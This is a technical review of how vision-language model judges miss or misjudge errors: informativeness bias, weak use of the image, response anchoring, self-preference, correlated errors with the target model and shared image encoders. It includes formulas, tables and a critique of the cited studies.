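*MJ1* (2026) calls it *visual grounding failure* when a judge beats chance but gives much the same scores with or without the image. The paper attributes this to training data in which fluent, long or well-formatted answers were usually better, so the judge learned to rely on those features.

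A small fall in accuracy when the image is removed doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. If the image corrected 10% of the verdicts and made another 9% wrong, removing it would lower accuracy by only one point. And when the wording already reveals the better answer, a judge can be right without the image. The size of the fall therefore depends on the pairs in the benchmark as well as on the judge.

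### The pull of the more informative answer

To find out what the judges were relying on, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more *informative* answer in each pair without seeing the image. An informative answer adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. People doing the same task agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of 100 pairs sampled from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other.

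The researchers then separated the pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues call this 59-point difference *informativeness bias*. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 79.9% and 39.3%. Both judges did worse than chance when people preferred the less informative answer, but this is hard to see from their overall accuracy because such pairs make up only 32% of the benchmark. With equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

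In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One said that the photograph doesn't show the name, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, but when asked directly for the park's name, the same model replied that the image didn't show it.

Length explains part of the bias. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, then kept only the pairs whose answers differed in length by at most five words. The gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

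The researchers assume that when people preferred the less informative answer, they did so because it was more correct. That is plausible for most of these pairs, but people may also prefer a short answer because the long one rambles. The image helped more on these pairs than on the others, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. So the judges used the image to some extent, but not enough to overcome their preference for detail.

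### Correcting the answers before comparing them

As a remedy, the judge can answer the question itself and then compare the two candidates with its own answer, but this lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by 1.4 points. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on the pairs where the less informative answer was better, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the others. The judge began to reject true details that its own answer didn't mention, just as text judges reject true sentences that a summary leaves out.

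Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers instead. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what conflicts with the image and removes unsupported claims, noting why. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the image doesn't confirm the exact model. It then merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor, and compares the original candidates with it. The anchor covers every detail either candidate mentioned, so the judge has less reason to penalise a true detail for being extra.

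On both benchmarks, BIRCH improved the scores of all eight judges tested, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o's score rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The stronger judges improved the most, probably because they make better corrections. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the method increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Much of the bias remained. On the pairs where the less informative answer was better, GPT-4o was right only 45.3% of the time, which is below chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 52.0% of the time. Sometimes the judge failed to correct an error and it passed into the anchor, as when an answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million. In another case, the anchor was accurate but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

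The correction step could also work on a single answer, since any factual change the judge makes points to a possible error. But Zou and colleagues tested BIRCH only on pairs of answers, so its false alarm rate on single answers is unknown.

### Changing the inputs and keeping the answer

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested single-answer scoring, which is closer to what a failure search needs. They collected 1,804 items based on 29 benchmarks and had 26 models rate responses from 1 to 10. They then changed the question, the image or both, and had the models rate the same responses again.

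Nine kinds of change make up the test. Five should lower the score, because they remove or replace something the judge needs. The other four should leave it alone:

- adding a detailed caption of the image to the question
- adding an unrelated image to a task that needs only text
- altering the image's appearance but not its content
- writing the question or its keywords on the image

For the five harmful changes, Lee and colleagues measure how far the score falls as a share of the largest possible fall. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, this is (y − ŷ) / (y − 1), with any rise counted as zero. A drop from 9 to 1 gives a value of 1, and a drop from 9 to 7 gives 0.25. The table shows the average over all the models and the results for four of them.

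| Change | All models | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| No question | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Black image and no question | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated image | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

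Nearly every judge detected when a response didn't fit the question, which is possible from the text alone. Many were much worse at detecting when a response described a different image. With GPT-5.1's average drop in score, a response rated 9 with its own image would still get about 6.6 with an unrelated one.

The harmless changes moved the scores too. When Lee and colleagues altered only an image's appearance, GPT-5.1's scores shifted by about 13% of the largest possible change, compared with a fall of 19% when they replaced the image with a black one. (The first figure also counts rises, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

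A model's general ability didn't predict these results well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are both strong models, but their results in the table differ enormously. Letting a model reason before scoring usually helped. Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, LLaVA-Critic-72B reacted less to a black or unrelated image than the 7B version did.

A judge may have no basis for choosing a score when the image is black, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could decline to answer. The judges declined on 7% to 26% of the items. Excluding those items lowered the averages over all nine changes by 0.02 to 0.05. But declining is often the right response to missing evidence, so the exclusion removes some of the judges' successes.

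Instructions can also help. A prompt that made the judge inspect the question, image and response in turn raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65. LLaVA-Critic-7B's average hardly changed.

### When the judge can read the image but follows the text

A target's real mistakes are harder to notice than a black image, and the judge may miss them because it misreads the image or because it trusts the answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* separates these causes with pairs of responses that make different claims about the image.

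The researchers took a collection of preferred responses and kept those that matched the known correct answer. For each response, a vision-language model such as GPT-5 listed up to six visual details that the question depended on but didn't state, such as a count, a colour or a position. The model then rewrote the response with one or a few of these details changed to contradict the image, while keeping the structure and reasoning. A second rewrite also introduced a logical error. The researchers discarded rewrites whose final answer was still correct.

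The untrained judges preferred the correct response more than 80% of the time when the other response had both a visual error and faulty reasoning. Their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower when the other response had only the visual error, because they could reject faulty reasoning without using the image.

To find the cause of the remaining mistakes, the researchers also asked each judge the underlying question directly. If the judge answered wrongly, they attributed its bad verdict to poor perception. If it answered correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response, they attributed the verdict to *response anchoring*, meaning the judge followed the text over its own reading of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on 30.5% of pairs, 14.0% through poor perception and 16.4% through anchoring. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, was wrong on 23.5%, 9.4% through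 poor perception and 14.1% through anchoring.

So in more than half of the bad verdicts, the judge had answered the question correctly on its own. The split is less certain than it looks, because a model can answer correctly by luck and the researchers tested only two small judges this way. But the result quantifies what Zou and colleagues showed with examples.

The researchers then trained judges to rank the correct response first, the one with only a visual error second, and the one with both errors last. A judge received a reward of 1 for this order, two-thirds or one-third for partly correct orders, and 0 for the reverse order. After this training, Flex-Judge-VL-7B was wrong on 14.3% of pairs, down from 23.5%. Anchoring errors fell by almost half, from 14.1% to 7.6%, and perception errors fell from 9.4% to 6.7%.

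The test pairs had the same kind of planted error as the training pairs, which favours the trained judge. On the human preferences in MLLM-as-a-Judge, its accuracy without ties rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison, training on ordinary preference pairs raised accuracy to 64.1%, and training on the altered pairs with the same kind of reward raised it to 64.4%, so the altered pairs added very little on general preferences. They may help more with detecting visual errors, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

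### Why a judge may look and still not react

Another way to test a judge is to change the image so that a false statement becomes true. Suppose a written solution says the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is actually green. The judge should reject the solution. If a tester then recolours the bar blue, the judge should change its verdict. If it doesn't, it seems to be ignoring the chart.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) disputes the inference that a low score means the judge ignored the image. The judge's verdict can change only if its reading of the chart changes. It may have processed the chart but failed to detect the new colour, or detected the colour but had its prior expectations override it. In either case it gets the same low score as a judge that never used the image.

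They propose using two measures together. The *grounding score* is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change when the image is re-encoded with its content intact. For the *detection rate*, the judge sees only the original image and scores a correct solution and a copy of it with one planted visual error. The rate is the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct solution higher.

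Let r₁ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and r₂ the share of edited ones. Khanbayov and Kurban assume that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the text's claim, and that the correct and false texts are equally plausible without the image. The judge then scores the correct text higher exactly when it reads the original image correctly, so the detection rate equals r₁.

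If the judge also never misreads the original as showing the planted false value, its verdict changes exactly when it reads the edited image correctly. The share of verdicts that change is then r₂. If s is the share that change after re-encoding, the grounding score is r₂ − s, and

r₁ − r₂ = detection rate − grounding score − s.

The left side is how much less accurately the judge reads the edited images than the originals. For InternVL3-8B on chart questions, the detection rate was 0.66, the grounding score was 0.29 and s was zero, so the difference was 0.37. A judge that ignored the image would have no basis for telling the two texts apart, so its true detection rate could not be above one half. A higher rate is therefore evidence that the judge uses the image, even if its grounding score is near zero.

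Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, for 36 combinations. The detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 combinations and above one half in 27. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about 54% of the edits to details it could read in the original images. In six combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above one half. Khanbayov and Kurban count these as false alarms because an auditor relying on the grounding score would wrongly conclude that the judge ignored the image.

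The objection is sound in principle, but most of the six cases are weak evidence. Two of the detection rates, 0.51 on 100 items and 0.56 on 16, are well within sampling error of 0.5. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.71 on 104 items, and Llama-3.2-Vision, at 1.00 on 22, were clearly above 0.5.

The Llama case also has an explanation other than edits the judge couldn't perceive. Llama's average score moved by 1.7 points out of 10 after the edits, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold used to turn them into verdicts. In another experiment, Khanbayov and Kurban changed bars in charts by varying amounts. Three of the four judges tested didn't react more often to larger changes, as they should have if they were missing edits that were hard to perceive.

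The earlier finding still suggests that judges use the image too little, but the claim that they are blind to it is too strong. Khanbayov and Kurban also criticise the image-removal test. Commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank but only 57% when it was an unrelated image, so some of their reaction was to the lack of any picture, not to the loss of what the original showed. This criticism also applies to Lee and colleagues' black images, but not to their unrelated ones. It doesn't account for response anchoring either, because that test left the images unedited.

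Detection rates were also low for seven of the nine judges, averaging between 0.48 and 0.65 over the four datasets, with ties counted as misses. VisualPRM-8B, which is trained to check reasoning step by step, reached 0.85, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge tested, reached 0.87. Gemini 3.5 Flash also had the highest grounding score, so the problem may be shrinking in newer models. Neither the detection rate nor the grounding score reliably predicted how often a judge would pick a visually wrong answer from a larger set, although eight judges are too few to settle that.

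### Which errors get through

In a search for failures, the wrong outputs most likely to get past the judge are fluent and detailed ones. Suppose an image shows a dining room with five chairs. One target model answers "four", while another describes four oak chairs with curved backs around a table set for dinner. Both make the same error, but the second answer's true details make it seem based on a close look at the image. If the judge misses more errors in answers like this, the list of failures will underrepresent them, and a target that gives more detail will seem to make fewer errors.

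The same bias can cause false alarms on cautious answers. If the target correctly replies that the photograph doesn't show the park's name, a judge that is biased toward detail may mark the reply as a failure.

It is uncertain how large these effects are in practice. The measurements of informativeness bias come from judges choosing between two answers on general quality. A judge that only has to decide whether a short answer such as "four" is right sees much less text that could bias it.

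Before starting a search, a tester can check, without collecting labels, whether the judge uses the image. The tester pairs outputs that the judge has accepted with the wrong photographs and runs the judge again. The judge should now reject nearly all the detailed descriptions. If it still accepts many, it is relying on the text. Passing this check shows only that the judge notices gross mismatches. To test whether it catches smaller errors, such as a miscounted chair, the tester needs to plant them in correct outputs and show these with the original photographs. The judge's threshold should be the same as in the search.

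For short questions, the tester can also have the judge answer from the image before it sees the target's answer, as Qi and Wang did, and then compare the two answers. The target's wording then can't influence how the judge reads the image. This doesn't help when the judge misreads the image in the same way as the target.

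## Judges related to the target by family or training data

A judge can miss a target's errors because it makes the same mistakes. How many it misses this way depends on how often the two models err on the same questions.

### How shared mistakes hide errors

Suppose a tester asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows exactly five chairs. The target answers wrongly at rate t and the judge at rate j. The judge answers every question itself and flags any target answer that differs from its own. Because there are only two possible answers, the models disagree if and only if exactly one of them is wrong. The judge therefore misses an error whenever both models are wrong, and flags a correct answer whenever only the judge is wrong.

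If the models' errors were unrelated, both would err on a share tj of the questions. The *error correlation* r measures how far the real overlap departs from this. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the models always err together. From the definition of correlation, the share of questions on which both err is

b = tj + r√(t(1 − t)j(1 − j)).

The judge flags the remaining t − b errors, along with j − b correct answers, so

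miss rate = b / t

precision = (t − b) / (t + j − 2b).

If the target errs on 20% of questions and the judge on 10%, the square root is 0.12. For 1,000 questions, of which the target gets 200 wrong, the formulas give:

| Error correlation | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 10% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 25% | 75% |
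| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 20 | 40% | 86% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

The last row is the highest correlation possible with these error rates, because the target then makes every mistake that the judge makes.

A more closely related judge raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. Someone who checks only the flagged answers will probably think the related judge is better. Agreement with human labels doesn't reveal the problem either, because misses replace false alarms and the judge still gives 100 wrong verdicts in every row. A higher correlation also makes the target look better, since the judge flags 26% of the answers at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.5.

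A weaker judge can therefore find more errors than a stronger one. A judge that errs on 20% of questions, independently of the target, misses 20% of the target's errors, while a judge that errs on 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between its errors and the target's, misses 40%. The weaker judge's precision is only 50%, however, which may be acceptable if people review the flagged answers.

Two unrelated models can have correlated errors because some photographs are harder than others. Suppose neither model errs on the easier half of the questions, while on the harder half the target errs 40% of the time and the judge 20%, independently of each other. Over all the questions, their error rates are 20% and 10%, but their errors have a correlation of 0.17 and the judge misses 20% of the target's errors. A positive correlation is therefore not evidence of shared parts or training data, though it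 means the judge misses more errors whatever the cause.

The formulas change when a question has many possible answers. If there are five chairs, the target says four and the judge says six, both are wrong but the judge still flags the error. Let a be the share of joint errors on which the two models give the same wrong answer. Then

miss rate = ab / t

precision = (t − ab) / (t + j − (1 + a)b).

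With a correlation of 0.5 and a = 0.6, the miss rate in the example falls from 40% to 24%, and precision rises slightly to 88%.

The 0.6 figure comes from text models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Open questions about images may differ, but wrong chair counts probably cluster around the right one, which would also make *a*, the rate of matching wrong answers, high.

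In the larger set, coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and so did having the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had no known connection. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A tester who picks a judge from another company may therefore still get one that shares the target's mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) also found correlated errors within families of vision-language models.

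Kim and colleagues also tested the rule behind these formulas by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and in some cases did so especially for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

### Twelve models scoring one another's captions

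*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether vision-language judges favour their own captions and those of related models. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for every one of 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions as references and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

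The raw scores depend on how generous the judge is, how good the captions are, and whether the judge favours the model that wrote them. DeepSeek-VL2 was a more generous judge than Molmo, for example, with an average score of 0.82 against 0.49 (rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The researchers put each judge's average score for each captioner into a 12-by-12 table, then removed the effect of judge generosity, followed by that of caption quality.

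They first took each judge's twelve averages, subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of the judge's overall generosity and shows how highly it rated each captioner relative to the other captioners. They then did the same across the twelve judges for each captioner, which removes the judges' shared view of that captioner's quality. Suppose that after the first step the judges place a captioner at 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one judge places it at 1.4. That judge's final value is (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 2, so it favours the captioner by two standard deviations.

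All twelve models had positive self-preference values for their own captions, both with and without references. If each sign were a coin toss, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. Removing the references lowered Gemini's value to 1.84 but raised GPT-4o's to 1.08, so references don't reliably reduce self-preference.

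These values are hard to compare between models because the second step divides by the spread among the judges. If the other judges nearly agree, a small difference in points can produce a large value. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, which InternVL2.5-8B nearly reached. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions exceptionally low, which widened the spread and reduced Qwen's value for its own captions. Without LLaVA-1.5, that value rose from 0.49 to 0.93.

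The method also defines quality as what the twelve judges agree on, without human labels. If all twelve overlooked the same kind of error, the table would show no preference.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Molmo-7B-D, Eagle2-9B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B all use a language model from the Qwen line. Nine of the 12 values that these four models gave one another were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four among the twelve models, although other groups may have tied with it. The four do not all use the same image encoder, so a shared encoder can't explain the whole pattern.

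LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, with values of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. Koyama and colleagues suggest that this is due to reused parts and training data, since LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. They inferred this from the models' histories and did not test it by changing one ingredient at a time. LLaVA-NeXT also has the same type of image encoder as LLaVA-1.5 and a language model from the same line, so any of these similarities could explain the preference. LLaVA-OneVision has a different encoder and language model, which makes training data or a common style a more plausible cause for that pair.

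A judge's preference for a model's captions matters to a failure search if it makes the judge overlook errors. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it the maximum of 1.0, above its average of 0.76 for its own captions. Similarly, DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.94 to a caption of its own that mistook a bow for a blowgun.

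The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors go undetected. The criteria in the scoring prompt also included whether a caption covered the important content without excess detail. A model may therefore favour its own captions for their choice of content, even if it would detect a false statement in them. The study covered only captioning, so its results may not apply to short answers such as "four".

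### What shared training data does to a judge

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, ran the kind of controlled experiment that the captioning study lacks, although with text models. They started with two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, and trained three versions of each on answers to the same 30,000 prompts. One version learned from GPT-4o's answers, one from Gemini 1.5 Flash's and one from Llama 3.3 70B's. These three teacher models then judged pairs of the student models. Since the versions of a student differed only in which model wrote their training answers, any difference in how the judges rated them had to come from the data.

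The researchers measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%. The score for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. It was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so shared training data doesn't always produce a preference.

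The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that generated the data. In the Mistral comparison, it was 23.6% for the same model, 8.9% for another model in the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o), and 2.8% for an older series from the same company. Whether two models come from the same company is therefore only a rough measure of how related they are.

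Much of this preference seems to be about style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was also smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. This suggests the preference may matter less for short factual answers about images than for free-form descriptions, where a familiar style could make a judge more likely to accept an invented detail.

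### Similar mistakes and higher scores

Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so a tester may not know how two models are related. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) instead measured similarity from the models' answers. Their measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. The *observed agreement* is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities.

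Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models. If the models assign average probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the correct answer, and every question has k options, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree 65% of the time if they were independent, which counts as zero similarity. If they agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. Unlike the correlation r, this measure doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, so it is closer to what determines the miss rate on questions with many answers.

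Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to the judge using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges tended to accept more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

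Judges may score similar models highly because those models' answers are correct, since a good judge should accept correct answers and strong models tend to resemble strong judges. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity measure doesn't fully remove this effect, so they also calculated *partial correlations*, which compare the parts of the judge's scores and of the similarity values that the models' accuracy doesn't predict.

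The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. Accuracy therefore explains much of the original 0.84 correlation, but similarity still accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

This control is imperfect because it used each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges scored free-text answers. If models similar to a judge were also better at free-text answers than their multiple-choice results suggest, they would deserve some of their higher scores. Goel and colleagues also note that they found only a correlation. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

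The experiment used only text. The closest multimodal tests compare judges with models from their own families rather than with models that make similar mistakes, so they don't directly replicate the experiment.

### Favouritism or difficult questions

A judge can also seem to favour its own wrong answers because it can't solve the questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers the replacement over a correct answer as often as it prefers its own wrong answer, it is having trouble with the questions, not favouring itself.

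On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the researchers found when repeating four earlier text studies. On one reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a higher chance. About half of the results remained statistically significant. For instance, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own weaker answers by 22.9 percentage points on a set of open-ended requests.

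*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of the preference strong models show for their own answers is justified, because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference persists mainly on questions that the judge itself answers badly.

Whether a judge misses an error because of favouritism or because the question is difficult matters little for a failure search, but it does matter when choosing a replacement judge. An unrelated judge removes any favouritism, but if it finds the same questions difficult, it will miss many of the same errors.

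*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures missed errors most directly. Twelve text models judged outputs against objective requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test, and programs determined the correct verdicts. The researchers divided each judge's miss rate on its own failures by its average miss rate on the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

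On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On software tests, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. Most were modest, such as 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5's was 20. Judges also tended to miss more failures by other models in their own family.

GPT-5's verdicts on the software tests were 97% accurate, so it probably missed few failures by other models. A ratio of 20 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it missed most of its own failures. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain the ratio. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. One plausible reason is that GPT-5 misunderstands a task when it writes the program, then misunderstands it in the same way when it judges the result.

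### Family effects in multimodal tests

Several recent multimodal benchmarks have tested for family preference and found little. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade five models on 522 questions about images and videos. After adjustment for each judge's general strictness, the judges scored their own company's models between 0.8 points lower and 1.1 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale. These differences are too small to show any preference.

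But these judges received a correct answer and a list of requirements for each question. They could compare texts without interpreting the image, so they had little opportunity to repeat the target's misreading. Still, when at least five models failed the same question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Without the correct answers, even a judge from another company might well have accepted many of those mistakes.

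*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, likewise found that a Qwen judge showed no preference for Qwen models. In a validation sample, the judge wrongly accepted 29 answers and wrongly rejected only 2, but its leniency depended on the type of question, not the model family. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), which tests how well models understand South Asian memes, compared judges' scores with human ratings. A Gemini judge's scores for Gemini models were within 0.06 points of the human scores when the models received cultural context. A Qwen judge gave Qwen3-VL-8B a score of 3.27, well below the human score of 3.80.

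Results were mixed when judges rated visual quality. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol rated their own videos 0.16 and 0.20 points higher than the other judges did. Gemini 4 Argon showed almost no preference for its own videos and rated the Gemini family slightly lower than the other judges did. *CapArena* (2025) found that captioning models' win rates based on GPT-4o's judgments differed from those based on human judgments by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The difference was 8.2 points with METEOR, a metric that measures word overlap with reference captions.

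In these tests, judges' general preference for models from their own family appears small and inconsistent, but the tests mostly measure average scores. A judge could score related models fairly on average and still miss the errors it shares with them. Saito and colleagues' finding that models tend to miss errors in their own captions is more relevant to a search for failures.

A tester can compare a related judge with an unrelated one by having people check a random sample of the target's outputs, then running both judges on the errors those people find. With 100 errors, miss rates of 10% and 40% would be easy to tell apart. Finding 100 errors takes about 500 outputs if the target errs on 20% of them, and about 5,000 if it errs on 2%. At ten seconds each, checking 5,000 outputs takes about 14 hours.

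## Judges that share the target's image-text encoder

A judge from another company and another model family can use the same image encoder as the target, because many developers reuse CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a few others. If two photographs show the same dog, facing left in the first and right in the second, and the encoder turns both into the same vectors, everything after the encoder receives identical input. A target asked "Is the dog facing left or right?" will treat the two photographs alike, and if it answers "left" for both, it is wrong about the second.

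A judge built on that encoder receives the same vectors, question and answer for both photographs, so it has no basis for accepting the answer for one and rejecting it for the other. Over many such pairs, it flags wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so its Youden's J is zero. Changing how strict the judge is would only change whether it accepts both answers or rejects both. A larger language model or longer reasoning wouldn't help, because neither adds information about which way the dog is facing.

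Real encoders rarely give two different images exactly the same vectors, and a later part of the model can learn to magnify a small difference. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each small square of the image and a summary vector for the whole image. CLIP compares only the summary vector with text, while LLaVA-1.5 passes the 576 vectors for the squares to its language model. Two photographs can have nearly identical summary vectors but different vectors for the squares around the dog's head.

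### When the encoder is the judge

In CLIPScore, the encoder is effectively the whole judge, because the score uses only the summary vector, with no language model to detect small differences afterwards.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, measured how much this matters by comparing CLIP's similarity score with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same image encoder with the same weights. LLaVA acted as a judge, and its matches were scored with VQAScore, the probability that it answers "yes" when asked about the caption. The tests used pairs of images and captions that differed in one respect, such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a table. A method passed only if it got both matches in a pair right, which guessing achieves 25% of the time.

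| Difference between the two images | CLIP similarity | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| On or under | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| In front or behind | 7.8% | 52.9% |

CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the individual left-or-right images, but got both images right in only 1.9% of pairs. These figures imply that it preferred the same caption for both images in about 94% of pairs, as a judge would if it couldn't tell the images apart.

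Li and colleagues then retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector. It scored 8.7% on the left-or-right pairs, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on the vectors for the squares. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data, with the image encoder frozen, didn't help, and neither did a stronger text encoder.

Comparing vectors by their angle can distinguish left from right. When LLaVA was converted into a model that produces one vector per image, its similarity score passed 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs with the question included in its input, and none without it. CLIP calculates its image vector without a question, so the same vector has to represent a dog's breed, colour and position, much like a caption written before the tester's question is known.

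Some of the missing detail is present even in CLIP's image vectors. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers on these vectors to detect an odd object, such as a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects in the image. The vectors therefore encode which colour belongs to which shape, but CLIP uses this information poorly when it compares images with text.

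Similarity scores are also less reliable for cluttered images. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), the more objects an image contains, the further its vector is from the vector for any one object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise are about as close to those labels as the real photograph. A tester who rejects statements below a fixed similarity score would then reject many true statements about a crowded dining room.

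However, the similarity score can be the better judge of object names. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *African or European Swallow?*, asked models to choose the correct animal, plant, dish or vehicle from four similar options. Three vision-language models consistently scored below the CLIP-type models whose image encoders they used. The gap ranged from under 10 points on man-made objects to 40–50 points on cat and dog breeds. If a target calls a Keeshond a Samoyed, CLIPScore may catch an error that a vision-language judge with the same encoder would accept.

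### Finding an encoder's confusions with a second encoder

A tester who suspects that an encoder confuses certain inputs can use a second encoder to find them. MultiMon, the system by Tong and colleagues, does this for text-to-image models. Many of these models turn the prompt into a vector with CLIP's text encoder, so if CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same vector, the two prompts will probably produce much the same picture.

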